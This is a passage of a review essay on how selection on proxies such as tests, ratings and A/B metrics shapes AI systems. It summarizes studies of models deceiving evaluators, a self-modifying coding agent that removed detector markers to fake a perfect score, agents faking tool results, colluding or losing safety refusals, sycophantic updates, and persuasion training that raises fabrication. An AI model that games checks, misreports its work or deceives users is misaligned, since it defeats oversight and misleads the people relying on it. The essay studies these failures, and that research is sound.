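Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, adds agents that care about the goal itself and decide how hard to work. The model represents the proxy and the goal as two directions separated by an angle γ. Each agent has a practice, represented by its own angle θ from the proxy direction. With effort e, it produces

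proxy value = e cos θ
goal value = e cos(γ − θ)

Suppose γ = 45° and two agents each exert 10 units of effort. One works purely for the proxy and produces 10 units of proxy value and 7.1 of goal value. The other works purely for the goal and produces 7.1 units of proxy value and 10 of goal value. The second agent would have to raise its effort to 14.1 to match the first agent's proxy score. This would double its cost, because cost grows with the square of effort.

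In each round, 100 agents adjust their effort to score above a threshold on the proxy, though they may also get satisfaction from serving the goal. Agents below the threshold risk elimination. A new agent replaces each one eliminated and inherits the practice of a randomly chosen winner, with a small mutation. The level of competition, c, is the share of agents below the threshold.

Whether the proxy stays useful depends first on the angle γ. Below 90°, even an agent that works only for the proxy contributes something to the goal, so a proxy that is easy to exploit can still be worth using. At 90° the agent's work does nothing for the goal, and above 90° it does harm.

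With γ = 45° and agents that don't value the goal, proxy output and goal output after 100 rounds were both highest at a competition level of c ≈ 0.6. Weaker competition gave agents little reason to work, while stronger competition discouraged those with no hope of winning and eliminated goal-oriented practices faster. With γ = 90°, proxy output still peaked at about 0.6, but goal output peaked at much weaker competition, so anyone who used the proxy to choose the level of competition would have set it too high for the goal.

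When agents did value the goal, their practices stopped drifting before they served only the proxy. An agent whose work barely served the goal got little satisfaction from it, put in less effort and tended to lose. The quality of the proxy and how strongly agents valued the goal determined where practices settled, and competition determined how fast they got there. Braganza calls the result *lock-in*, meaning that the system is stable even though its members know it serves their shared goal poorly.

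This limit probably wouldn't apply to fixed-proxy AI agents. It works because people lose motivation when their work seems pointless.

### AI models selected by an alignment test

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulates AI models that evaluators select with an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as the evaluators want. Each model holds a set of "beliefs", meaning any information that influences its behavior. A belief has a signal, which is how good it looks on the test, and a true value, which is how much good or harm it does in the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its signal is positive and its true value is negative.

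In the simplest version, signals and values follow bell curves centered on zero, with correlation ρ. The expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

If ρ = 0.5, arcsin(ρ) is π/6, so the share is 1/4 − 1/12 = 1/6, or about 17 percent. With no correlation it is 25 percent, and with ρ = 0.8 it is about 10 percent. Half of all beliefs have positive signals, so at ρ = 0.8 about one in five of those beliefs is harmful.

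Each test question activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's score, F, is the average signal of the activated beliefs. Eicher uses a *softmax* rule, which makes a model's chance of becoming a parent proportional to e^(βF), where β sets the strength of selection. True value has no direct effect on this chance. A model that scores 0.1 higher than another is 1.1 times as likely to be copied at β = 1 and 4.5 times as likely at β = 15.

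Eicher built the simulation up in five levels:

| Level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 0 | Exact copying, with ρ and β varied one at a time |
| 1 | ρ and β varied together |
| 2 | Three clusters of beliefs instead of one bell curve |
| 3 | Mutation, and questions that activate similar beliefs together |
| 4 | Tests that change and evaluators that improve |

At level 0, the outcome depended largely on the correlation ρ. As ρ rose from 0 to 1, the average final value rose from −0.03 to 0.40 and the deceptive share fell from 35 percent to zero. The strength of selection, β, made little difference, and the final value stayed between 0.17 and 0.23 at every β tested. As in the two-type model, stronger selection mainly sped up the outcome.

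The three clusters at level 2 make the test much less informative. Benign and deceptive beliefs have the same average signal but opposite average values, while neutral beliefs are low on both. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10 percent of the initial beliefs, deceptive beliefs made up about 32 percent at the end. When it supplied half, the final figure was 55 percent. The initial and final percentages aren't directly comparable, because the final ones include every harmful belief with a positive signal, and some of those come from the benign and neutral clusters.

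Mutation at level 3 introduced new variants for selection to act on. At β = 15, it raised the average final test score from 0.70 to 0.96. The population's value to the world did not improve, averaging −0.06 under weak selection with mutation and −0.08 under strong selection.

### Refreshing the test

At level 4, Eicher compared several changes with a baseline that had a fixed test and fixed evaluators. When only the questions changed, to target common deceptive beliefs, scores stayed about the same and true value fell by 0.06. Eicher suggests that the new questions may have temporarily disrupted the population.

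The simulation represents better evaluators by gradually raising the correlation between signal and value. This reduced the deceptive share by a statistically significant 4.4 percentage points, but it also lowered average scores by 0.10. Eicher treats the lower scores as a drawback, since developers want high scores. The drop may partly be a correction, because better evaluators stop giving high scores to harmful beliefs.

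Combining better evaluators, tests that change, and mutation cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value by 0.12, with no significant change in scores. It was the only scenario that reduced deception without lowering scores. Eicher attributes this to synergy, but scores may have held steady simply because mutation alone raised them by 0.15, which would more than offset the loss from better evaluators. Eicher did not test the changes in pairs, so it isn't clear whether all three were necessary.

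The difference between new questions and better scoring also matters for real benchmarks. *GrowLoop* (2026) notes that earlier self-updating benchmarks changed their test cases but not their scoring rubrics, and proposes revising the rubrics too. New cases can catch a system that has memorized the old ones, but not one that exploits a flaw in the scoring, since the new cases are scored the same way.

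*Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes such a flaw in a search that used a language model to evolve better programs. One task was to balance the load among a model's "experts", the specialized parts that share its work. The language model achieved excellent balance by giving zero weight to 97 percent of them. The same trick would probably have scored well on new workloads under the same scoring method. The paper recommends combining several measures, such as correctness and efficiency, and adding tests designed to expose cheating.

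Where the scoring is reliable, changing the tasks may help more. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, evolved AI agents that write mathematical proofs, and a program called Lean checked whether each proof was correct. In one run the benchmark stayed fixed, while in the other, new tasks replaced some of those that every agent had solved, and the tasks got harder as the agents improved. After 15 generations, the researchers tested selected agents on 244 separate problems. The best agent from the changing benchmark solved 45.1 percent, the best from the fixed benchmark solved 32.0 percent, and the agent that both runs started from solved 12.7 percent.

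This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of refreshing the tasks, because their difficulty changed too. Each kind of benchmark also had only one run, and Li and colleagues tested more agents from the run with the changing benchmark, which gave it more chances to produce a high result. Even with a reliable checker, a good score did not guarantee general ability. One agent selected from generation 9 of the changing run solved only 11.9 percent of the separate problems, slightly fewer than the starting agent did.

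### How score and worth are linked

The simulations reach different conclusions largely because they assume different links between the score and what it stands for.

| Model | Assumed link | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Smaldino and McElreath | Care reduces the number of publishable results | Care collapses |
| Stewart and Plotkin | Care also leads to better hypotheses, which are easier to publish | Care rises or collapses, depending on the starting point |
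| Braganza | Proxy and goal overlap partly, and agents may value the goal | Practices stop short of serving only the proxy |
| Eicher, one bell curve | Signal and value are correlated across all beliefs | Deception falls as the correlation rises |
| Eicher, three clusters | Harmful beliefs can look as good as benign ones | Deception persists at every selection strength |

Harris also assumes that capability and deception contribute to fitness separately and evolve independently. Selection can therefore make a population more capable and more deceptive at the same time.

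Eicher's two distributions differ most at the top of the scale. With a single bell curve and ρ = 0.8, a belief whose signal is one standard deviation above average has a 9 percent chance of being harmful. At two standard deviations, the chance is 0.4 percent, so a very high signal is strong evidence of worth. With the clustered distribution, a high signal rules out most neutral beliefs but barely helps separate benign beliefs from deceptive ones. An evaluator who knew only the overall correlation could not tell which distribution applied.

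Smaldino and McElreath argue that if a mechanism can't work in a model, it can't explain what happens in reality. Their simulation passes that test by showing that methods can deteriorate without any dishonesty. It can't show that this is what happened in psychology or medicine, and Stewart and Plotkin reversed the result by changing the assumed effect of effort. For AI, the corresponding question is whether a system's score rises or falls when it checks its work. A developer can measure this directly by giving the same system different amounts of time for checking, then comparing its scores with a careful audit of its results. If more checking improves the audited results but lowers the score, selection on that score will tend to remove checking.

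## When AI systems design their successors

In most of the models so far, new variants arise at random or come from human developers. But AI agents can now rewrite their own code and instructions, and later agents build on the result. An agent that designs its successor can aim for an improvement instead of relying on random changes, so its lineage may adapt much faster. Whether people benefit depends on how the agent, or whoever evaluates it, measures improvement.

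### Three speeds of adaptation

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three ways a population can adapt. It uses the setting of Brennan and colleagues, in which a lineage grows fastest when the share of its copies choosing an action matches how often the environment rewards that action.

In the main example, the share of generations in which the environment rewards action A rises permanently from 40 to 60 percent. One individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already chooses A 60 percent of the time, while the rest still choose it 40 percent. Lo and Zhao calculate how long the population takes to remove 99 percent of its growth regret, the long-run growth it loses by behaving in the old way.

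Under *Darwinian* adaptation, lineages don't change their behavior, so the correct lineage has to outgrow the other. Under *Lamarckian* adaptation, members of the lagging lineage also learn, and their successors inherit what they learned. Under *agent-directed* adaptation, an agent first creates variants of itself, an evaluator keeps the best one, and that variant then learns.

| | What the lagging lineage does each generation | Generations needed |
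|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Nothing | 145 |
| Lamarckian | Learning closes 10 percent of the gap | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | The variant closes up to half of the gap, then learning closes 10 percent of the rest | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | The same, starting from the best of ten | 3.9 |

Darwinian adaptation is slow because the correct lineage starts out so rare, and without it the population would never adapt. Lamarckian and agent-directed adaptation don't need that lineage. But Lamarckian adaptation is faster than Darwinian only if agents learn well enough. If learning closed just 1 percent of the gap each generation, Lamarckian adaptation would take 223 generations, longer than selection alone would take, because a little learning also reduces the correct lineage's advantage. Agent-directed adaptation would still be fast, because search closes much of the gap by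 itself.

The model is generous to search, since every variant moves in the right direction and only the distance is random.

### Searching for the wrong target

Lo and Zhao then suppose that the evaluator is wrong. In each generation, the agent creates variants that move toward the evaluator's target, the evaluator keeps the one closest to that target, and learning moves that variant closer still. The two lineages reproduce only after these steps, and their success depends on the actions that the environment actually rewards. The small correct lineage does not use the evaluator at any stage.

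Their fifth theorem describes the result in three parts:

- Measured against the evaluator's target, the agent's regret falls toward zero exactly as fast as it would with a correct evaluator, and creating more variants makes it fall faster.
- Measured against the real environment, the agent's regret levels off above zero, at the regret of the target itself.
- The true regret of the whole population still falls to zero, because the correct lineage eventually outgrows the agent's. The long-run rate of this decline is twice the regret of the target.

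Suppose the best behavior is to choose A 60 percent of the time, but the evaluator's target is 55 percent. With the settings above and one variant, the agent's measured regret falls at a long-run rate of about 0.82 per generation, so it shrinks by more than half each time. The regret of the target is

0.6 ln(0.6/0.55) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) ≈ 0.0051

so selection corrects the population at a rate of only about 0.01, or 1 percent per generation.

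The agent's true regret has fallen from 0.081 to 0.0051, but this improvement makes its lineage harder to displace. The correct lineage would have reached half the population in about 114 generations if the agent's lineage had stayed at 40 percent. The correct lineage needs about 1,800 generations when the agent's lineage is at 55 percent.

A smaller evaluator error does less damage per generation but lasts longer, and in this model the total damage is the same. Once the correct lineage has taken over, nearly all members of the population descend from the one in 10,000 that behaved correctly from the start. The population is therefore about one ten-thousandth of the size it would have reached if all of them had behaved correctly from the start, however small the error was.

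An agent whose search used up resources would not notice an error in its target either. Lo and Zhao show that such an agent should weigh the resources each variant takes against how much it speeds up adaptation. Measured progress is equally fast whether the target is right or wrong, so the agent would try the same number of variants in both cases.

The slow correction also depends on favorable assumptions. Copying follows real outcomes, so selection has an outcome weight of 1, and the evaluator affects only what the agent searches for and learns. If the evaluator's target also determined copying, the lineage at 55 percent would outgrow the correct one. There must also be a correct lineage that does not learn from the faulty evaluator. A developer that trained and promoted all its agents using the same flawed measure would get no correction.

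### A tree of possible programs

In Lo and Zhao's model, behavior moves along a line toward a target, but a real redesign can produce something quite unlike its parent. Harris represents this with a tree. Each point on the tree is a program, and its branches lead to the successors it might design, each with some probability. No branch leads back to an earlier program, whereas mutations in DNA can reverse. Humans set each program's fitness by deciding how much computing power its successors get, but they do not control which successors it designs.

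Fitness therefore won't necessarily rise. If every program along a branch designs only worse successors, fitness falls in every generation, whatever people reward, because people can only run or reject the designs that programs propose.

A program's own fitness is also a poor guide to its long-run success. Suppose program A has a fitness of 2, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, and all its descendants have 1.1. If both start with equal numbers, A's lineage is twice as large after one generation, but B's overtakes it in the ninth.

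The *lineage exponent* measures this difference. It is a lineage's long-run average growth factor per generation, or more exactly the geometric mean of the lineage's average fitness in each generation. Here it is 1 for A and 1.1 for B. A successor can't have a higher exponent than its parent, because the parent's lineage includes the successor's. Harris shows that when all these averages exist, the share of the population descended from a program with a lower exponent than the original ancestor's tends to zero.

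Some engineers already select agents in a similar way. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which guides the evolution of agents by scoring each clade, meaning an agent and its descendants.

Harris also finds that average fitness does reach its maximum if every program has at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a *locked* copy, which has the same fitness and reproduces only itself. Suppose η is 0.1 and the highest fitness any program can reach is 2. Locked copies of that program double in number each generation. Programs that still redesign themselves lose at least a tenth of their successors to locking, so their numbers grow by a factor of at most 1.8. Locked copies with nearly the highest fitness therefore take over. The proof requires an upper limit on fitness, because otherwise large groups of unfit programs can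 keep reappearing.

This guarantee produces a population in which almost no program designs anything new. Locking preserves good designs if fitness measures usefulness well, but if fitness is a faulty proxy, locking preserves the designs that exploit it best, and few programs remain that could produce a better design.

When fitness and usefulness are only partly correlated, the result depends on how useful the fittest programs are. Harris proves that if the average usefulness of programs at each fitness level is bounded and varies continuously with fitness, the population's expected usefulness approaches the average at the highest fitness level. That average may be high or low, as Eicher's two distributions of beliefs illustrate. The theorem does not rule out a bad outcome if some programs can do unlimited harm, because even a tiny share of them can outweigh all the others.

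### Deception and objective tests

In Harris's model, capability and the deception of evaluators add separately to a program's fitness and evolve independently. If capability can add up to 10 units and deception up to 1, the highest possible fitness is 11, which a program reaches only when both are at their maximum. Under the locking condition, the population approaches maximum capability and deception, even though deception adds so little.

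The result relies heavily on independence. If deceiving people used capacity that a program needed for its tasks, or if evaluators grew more suspicious as deception spread, selection could settle on less than the maximum amount of deception. But selection would still favor some deception unless even the first small amount lowered fitness.

Harris therefore suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgment. Because no person would grade the test, selection would no longer specifically favor programs that charm or deceive human evaluators, though Harris concedes that programs could still exploit flaws in the test.

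In the two-type model, an automated test would set g to zero, because it would no longer penalize revising agents for working code that programmers dislike. But if the test still passed all of the fixed-proxy agent's broken code, the outcome weight that revising agents need would fall only from 0.42 to 0.25, using the earlier numbers.

In some fields, passing an objective test is very close to achieving the intended goal. Lo and Zhao describe how about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked together in 2026 on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The agents took about 88 hours to reach a solution and 17 more to formalize and verify it in Lean, a proof checker. If the formal statement is right, a proof that passes Lean's check is correct, so an agent can't pass with a proof that only looks convincing. Most software has no test this complete.

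### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a population of coding agents that edit their own code. The underlying language model stays the same, but the program around it evolves, including the agent's editing tools and the way it organizes its work.

The system starts with one agent and keeps an archive of its working descendants. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive, favoring agents with high scores and few children. A language model reads the parent's test logs and proposes an improvement, the parent adds it to its own code, and a benchmark scores the child. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 percent. The best agent from that run also did better on Polyglot, a different programming benchmark, scoring 28.9 percent compared with 14.2 percent for the original agent.

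In another experiment, the team asked the system to stop the language model from faking tool use. The model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its results, such as a report that all tests had passed, without running anything. To detect this, the team added markers to the records of real tool use, and a program searched for those markers in the model's own text, where they would reveal an imitation. The agents couldn't see the checking code while they modified themselves.

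After 150 rounds, one agent had a perfect score of 2. Lo and Zhao explain that it had removed the markers the detector relied on without solving the underlying problem. Another agent had reduced the problem somewhat but scored only 1.67.

This test was objective in the sense Harris recommends, because a program did the scoring. But a selector that kept only the top scorer would have kept the agent that disabled the detector and dropped the one that had made some progress. An automated test also doesn't fully protect people from deception, since anyone who trusted the perfect score would have believed that the fake results had stopped. Zhang and colleagues report that this kind of exploitation was more common when agents could see the checking code, so hiding the code helped but didn't fully prevent it.

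### Were the edits really directed?

In Lo and Zhao's model, agents adapt quickly because every variant is an improvement. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026), a study of public logs from six runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, found that the system's edits were much less reliable.

The system usually picked one of the parent's failed tasks at random as the basis for the next edit. If the edit responded to that failure, the child should have fixed it more often than the parent's other failures. Of 145 edits that He could test, 12 fixed the chosen failure, while chance would have produced about 16. A typical edit in the main SWE-bench run fixed about 7 tasks and broke about 6 others. Edits made by better agents were no better than those made by weaker ones.

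Most of the improvement may therefore have come from selection. In one run, every working child replaced its parent regardless of its score, and the best score in 80 rounds was 23.3 percent. He also simulated the main run with edits that had no effect on average, so that only selection could raise the score. The median best score was 51 percent, almost the same as the real result. Other explanations remain possible, but selection among undirected edits would have been enough to produce the improvement.

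The logs also show two of the conditions that selection needs. Edits changed scores by very different amounts, and children inherited much of the difference between their parents' scores. In the main run, if one parent scored 10 points higher than another, its child scored about 6.5 points higher on average. Agents that edited themselves also produced working children more often than the original agent did when it edited its descendants. This helps a lineage grow even if the children score no better, an advantage of the kind the lineage exponent measures.

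Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, made the edits, and newer models may direct their changes better. Even small models can do so in the right conditions. In one of the study's controlled experiments, one model's repair rate rose by 20 percentage points when it was shown the failure it had to fix instead of a similar one. A second model's rate rose by 7 points, which was not statistically significant.

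Zhang and colleagues did not let agents change the rules for choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that later systems such as Hyperagents also let agents edit the procedure that produces modifications. An agent that could edit its evaluator as well could raise its score without finding a flaw in the evaluator.

### What agents lose as they improve

Agents can also change without a new release, by storing memories, writing tools or training on data they generate. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested how such changes affect safety and called the harmful side effects *misevolution*.

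| What changed | How it changed | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow | 20 rounds of search for higher scores on programming problems | Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent |
| Memory | Three rounds of summarizing lessons from software problems | Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent |
| Tools | Agents made tools for one task and could reuse them in a riskier one | Behavior was unsafe in 65.5 percent of cases, averaged over eight models |
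| Model weights | Training on tasks that the model had generated | Safety scores fell in every model tested |

The tool experiment has no earlier score to compare with, so it shows a high rate of unsafe behavior but not a decline.

The workflow result is most relevant to objective tests, because the search selected workflows by their performance on automatically graded programming problems. The search started with a workflow that wrote a single answer. In a seemingly harmless change, the winning workflow wrote three answers and chose among them. It tended to choose the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could be the most complete piece of malicious code. The programming score didn't measure safety, so this risk didn't count against the workflow.

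The other changes are closer to Lamarckian adaptation, because the agent carries forward what it has learned. Such changes can be sudden. In a simulated customer service job, an agent's safety stayed roughly constant for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. This one misleading rating was enough to give the agent a bad proxy. By round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with high ratings, and its safety score collapsed.

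*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) studied how agents lose a useful habit that carries a penalty. Its agents solved math problems either by direct reasoning, with a penalty of 0.2 units, or with a coding tool, with a penalty of 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on a simple problem and 5 on a hard one. Both methods usually work on simple problems, so using the tool there just adds 0.5 units of penalty. On hard problems, the tool is worth using if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points.

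The researchers had trained one small model to use the tool through reinforcement learning. The model used it on 57 percent of hard problems at first, but on only 17 percent after working through five simple ones. Its accuracy on hard problems fell from 59 to 45 percent. The same model without this training ended at 50 percent accuracy, so the training no longer gave any advantage.

The tool resembles checking in the two-type model, because using it takes extra work on every task but helps only on some. Nobody retrained the model or selected among versions of it between rounds. A record of a few easy successes in its instructions was enough to make it stop using the tool on most hard problems. Accuracy rose and fell, so the evidence that the model became less accurate is weaker than the evidence that it stopped using the tool.

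Habits can spread between agents too. In a second experiment, groups of eight agents chose whether to collude, and colluders benefited only if enough agents joined them. When two or four colluders were enough, collusion increased over three rounds, even among models trained to avoid it. When six or eight were needed, early attempts failed and collusion often fell almost to zero. With a threshold of four, the more effective training method had cut the initial collusion rate from 77 to 36 percent, but it didn't stop agents from learning that collusion was rewarded. Training had a more lasting effect in a bargaining game, where models trained to keep to an assigned role rarely departed from it over six rounds, while the untrained model did so increasingly often.

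The remedies Shao and colleagues tried were easy to apply but only partly worked. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54 to 67 percent, still far below the original 99 percent. Extra safety training after a model had trained on its own tasks raised its safety score from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, also below its starting level.

The researchers gave agents public software with hidden malicious code and asked them to turn it into a tool. The best model refused 7 percent of the time, and 69 percent when the instructions also told it to judge the software's safety first. That was the largest gain, but an instruction like this works only for dangers somebody has foreseen.

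## Competition between deployed systems

When companies sell AI systems, customers do much of the evaluation through what they buy, rate highly and keep using. They can judge an answer's tone at once, but they may find out only later, or never, whether it was right.

In the selection loop, a company releases a version, users respond, the company keeps the changes that gained users, and rivals imitate them. According to OpenAI, every major update to GPT-4o involved new post-training, the stage that shapes a finished base model's behavior. A new version therefore inherits a base model and a post-training recipe, including the choice of reward signals and the weight of each. A proxy used as a reward signal can keep shaping new versions after the first model trained on it has been replaced.

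Users' responses persist in their ratings, which can become training data, and in their habits, such as expecting a chatbot to be warm. Rivals usually can't copy a commercial model's weights, but they can copy its tone, its features and any methods its developer has published. Copying probably favors traits that are easy to see. A rival can directly observe an assistant charming people, but if the assistant succeeds by checking its work in the background, the rival sees only correct answers and has to work out how it produces them.

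### A/B tests and leaderboards

Before launching a model, OpenAI tests it on a small number of users in an A/B test. The company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If it launches the model, all users receive it, and later versions can reuse its training recipe. This process selects among models, even if nobody at the company intends to produce one that flatters users.

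With large tests, developers can act on differences too small for a reviewer to notice. Suppose 50 percent of users return the next day, and a slightly more flattering version raises this to 50.5 percent. With a million users in each group, the difference is about seven times its standard error. The test would almost certainly detect it, even though someone reading transcripts might see no change.

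Small changes can also accumulate undetected. If each test compares a candidate only with the version it would replace, twenty updates that each add a little flattery could all pass without anyone comparing the last version with the original. And if flattery makes people trust chatbots less in general, usage may fall equally in both test groups, leaving the difference between them unchanged.

The metric matters more here than the method. An A/B test that measured whether users' code still worked a month later would select for systems that write working code. A company largely sets the outcome weight, a, for that round of selection by choosing what to measure.

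Leaderboards, which rank models by test scores or people's votes, also contribute to selection if developers use the rankings to decide what to release or customers use them to decide what to buy. A leaderboard that lets developers test several variants privately and publish only the best result adds another round of selection. If a developer enters ten equally good variants and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be, on average, about 15 points above the variants' true level.

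That advantage was luck, so scoring the winner again with fresh votes would remove it. But if the ten variants differ in how much they flatter voters, the top one will probably be among the most flattering, and more votes would make this more certain. A rival that enters only one variant is at a disadvantage in both cases, so it has a reason to enter several too.

Training on preferences between answers has some effect on the style of real models. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) examined three series of openly published models at successive stages of training. Structured formatting, such as lists and headings, became 15 to 24 percentage points more common in the preference stage, then stayed level in the final stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify.

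### The update that won and was withdrawn

OpenAI released a flattering update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, because it had won its A/B test. By Sunday, April 27, the company had decided that the model's behavior was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

User feedback contributed to both decisions. The A/B test had measured a small group's reactions, while the complaints after the full launch were about the model's general manner. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

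OpenAI doesn't mention customers leaving in its account. It overruled the metric because the model fell short of OpenAI's own expectations, so the episode is weak evidence that a market corrects such faults on its own. The flattery was also blatant, and a milder form might have kept its advantage.

After the April update, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception and unreliable behavior, even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy. A veto can protect the intended objective better than a higher outcome weight, because no amount of popularity can offset it. But OpenAI could have blocked the April update too, so the veto's effectiveness depends largely on whether the company uses it when the metrics are favorable.

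### Do people prefer flattery?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often eleven models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39 percent of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 Reddit forum posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and the community decided that they had. The models sided with the poster in 51 percent of these cases. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* gives a range from 18 percent for Gemini to 79 percent for Qwen. Competing products therefore differ widely in this trait, and selection requires such variation.

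Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects, using preregistered analyses. In two, participants imagined themselves in disputes where the Reddit community had found the writer at fault, and each read a reply that either endorsed or criticized the writer's conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns.

After the live chats, people who had used the flattering version rated themselves 25 percent more "in the right" than the others did, and 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. Yet participants across the experiments rated flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and said they were about 13 percent more likely to return.

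People did prefer the flattering system in this sense, but the experiments differed from a real market. Each participant used only one version, so nobody chose between the two, and participants stated an intention to return but did not have to act on it. Cheng and colleagues compared the flattering version with a critical one and had no neutral version, because people often took neutral replies as approval. A tactful but honest system might do better than the critical one did. In the live chats, some participants may also have been right about their conflict.

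Developers have noticed the preference. The Decoder reports that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, said developers deliberately trained for sycophancy after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities.

### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to compete for approval and measured what else changed. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for real political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini from short biographies chose between them.

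The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, in two ways. *Rejection fine-tuning* trains a model to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. *Text feedback* does the same and also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two versions. Each trained model then competed against its untrained original on 1,024 new items per task.

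In their summary, El and Zou pair a 6.3 percent increase in sales with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 percent gain in votes with 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5 percent gain in engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation and 16.3 percent more encouragement of harmful behavior. Only the social media figures all come from the same trained model. The model that increased sales by 6.3 percent misrepresented products only 5.7 percent more often.

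The gains are percentage points above an even split in head-to-head contests, not ordinary growth in sales or votes. The next table pairs each gain with the same model's harms.

| Trained model | Points above an even split | Messages with the fault, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.3 | Misrepresentation: 2.3% → 2.4% |
| Sales, Llama, text feedback | 5.9 | Misrepresentation: 2.3% → 2.6% |
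| Elections, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.4 | Disinformation: 5.7% → 7.0%; populism: 26.7% → 30.0% |
| Elections, Llama, text feedback | 4.9 | Disinformation: 5.1% → 6.4%; populism: 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen, text feedback | 7.5 | Disinformation: 1.7% → 4.8%; harmful encouragement: 1.6% → 1.9% |

Most of these faults remained rare, and detected lies can't account for most of the success. Even if every misrepresenting pitch by the text-feedback sales model won its contest, those pitches would add at most 1.3 of the model's 5.9 points, because they make up 2.6 percent of the total and each would have had an even chance anyway. By the same calculation, disinformation accounts for at most 2.4 of the 7.5 points on social media. The rest came from messages without a detected falsehood, perhaps through livelier writing, and much of the deception may have spread only because it accompanied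 the traits that win.

The measures were crude. A post counted as disinformation if it included any figure missing from the source, such as a death toll raised from "at least 78" to 80. The results also depended on the audience. Of the 20 rates, one for each combination of model, training method and fault, 18 rose with the audience built from biographies and 13 rose with a second audience described only by traits such as age and income. Misrepresentation and populism increased in every case with both audiences, while the other faults sometimes declined.

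### What simulated audiences leave open

El and Zou tested one of their sales models on people. Thirty-eight participants compared the trained model's descriptions of 49 products with the original model's and chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 percent, almost exactly as the simulation had predicted. If buyers kept choosing between two randomly drawn sellers at these odds, and sellers were copied in proportion to their sales, the trained version would grow from 1 percent of the market to half in roughly 40 rounds.

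Nobody in either test received the product, so a buyer who had read that a watch case was silicone could not find out if that was false, return the watch and leave a bad review. Fitness depended entirely on the proxy, so the experiment shows what can happen when the outcome weight is zero. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabrications. They also trained each model only once, against its own alternative outputs, without rivals that adapted in response.

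No direct replication seems to have appeared, but a related experiment found much larger effects. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used records of historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. One model played the prosecutor and had to argue from a fixed list of evidence. Another played the juror and gave a probability of conviction after each of three turns. The prosecutor's reward was essentially how far it raised that probability.

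Training raised the average increase from 0.49 to 0.86 for one model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for another when the juror began at 10 percent. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. One model used false information in 73 percent of trials after training against a neutral juror, and in nearly all trials after training against the stubborn one. Models may therefore fabricate more for a skeptical audience, unless that audience can check the claims.

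Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from fabrication. As training continued, the models became worse at recognizing fabrications, including those from earlier stages. Teaching them to recognize fabrications did not reliably make them more honest, which suggests that being able to check claims helps little unless acting on the result is rewarded. The best compromise combined guidance on acceptable methods, honest examples and penalties for misconduct.

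Competing agents can also deceive each other without any such training. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,583 emails between models running rival vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. It classed 12.6 percent as misaligned, mostly because of false factual claims. An agent that had received a misaligned email had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back, although this association doesn't prove causation.

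A model's rank by profit when it ran a business alone did not predict how often it sent misaligned emails. Selection would depend on whether deception raised profits in the competitive market, which this comparison doesn't show.

### Reputation, checking and liability

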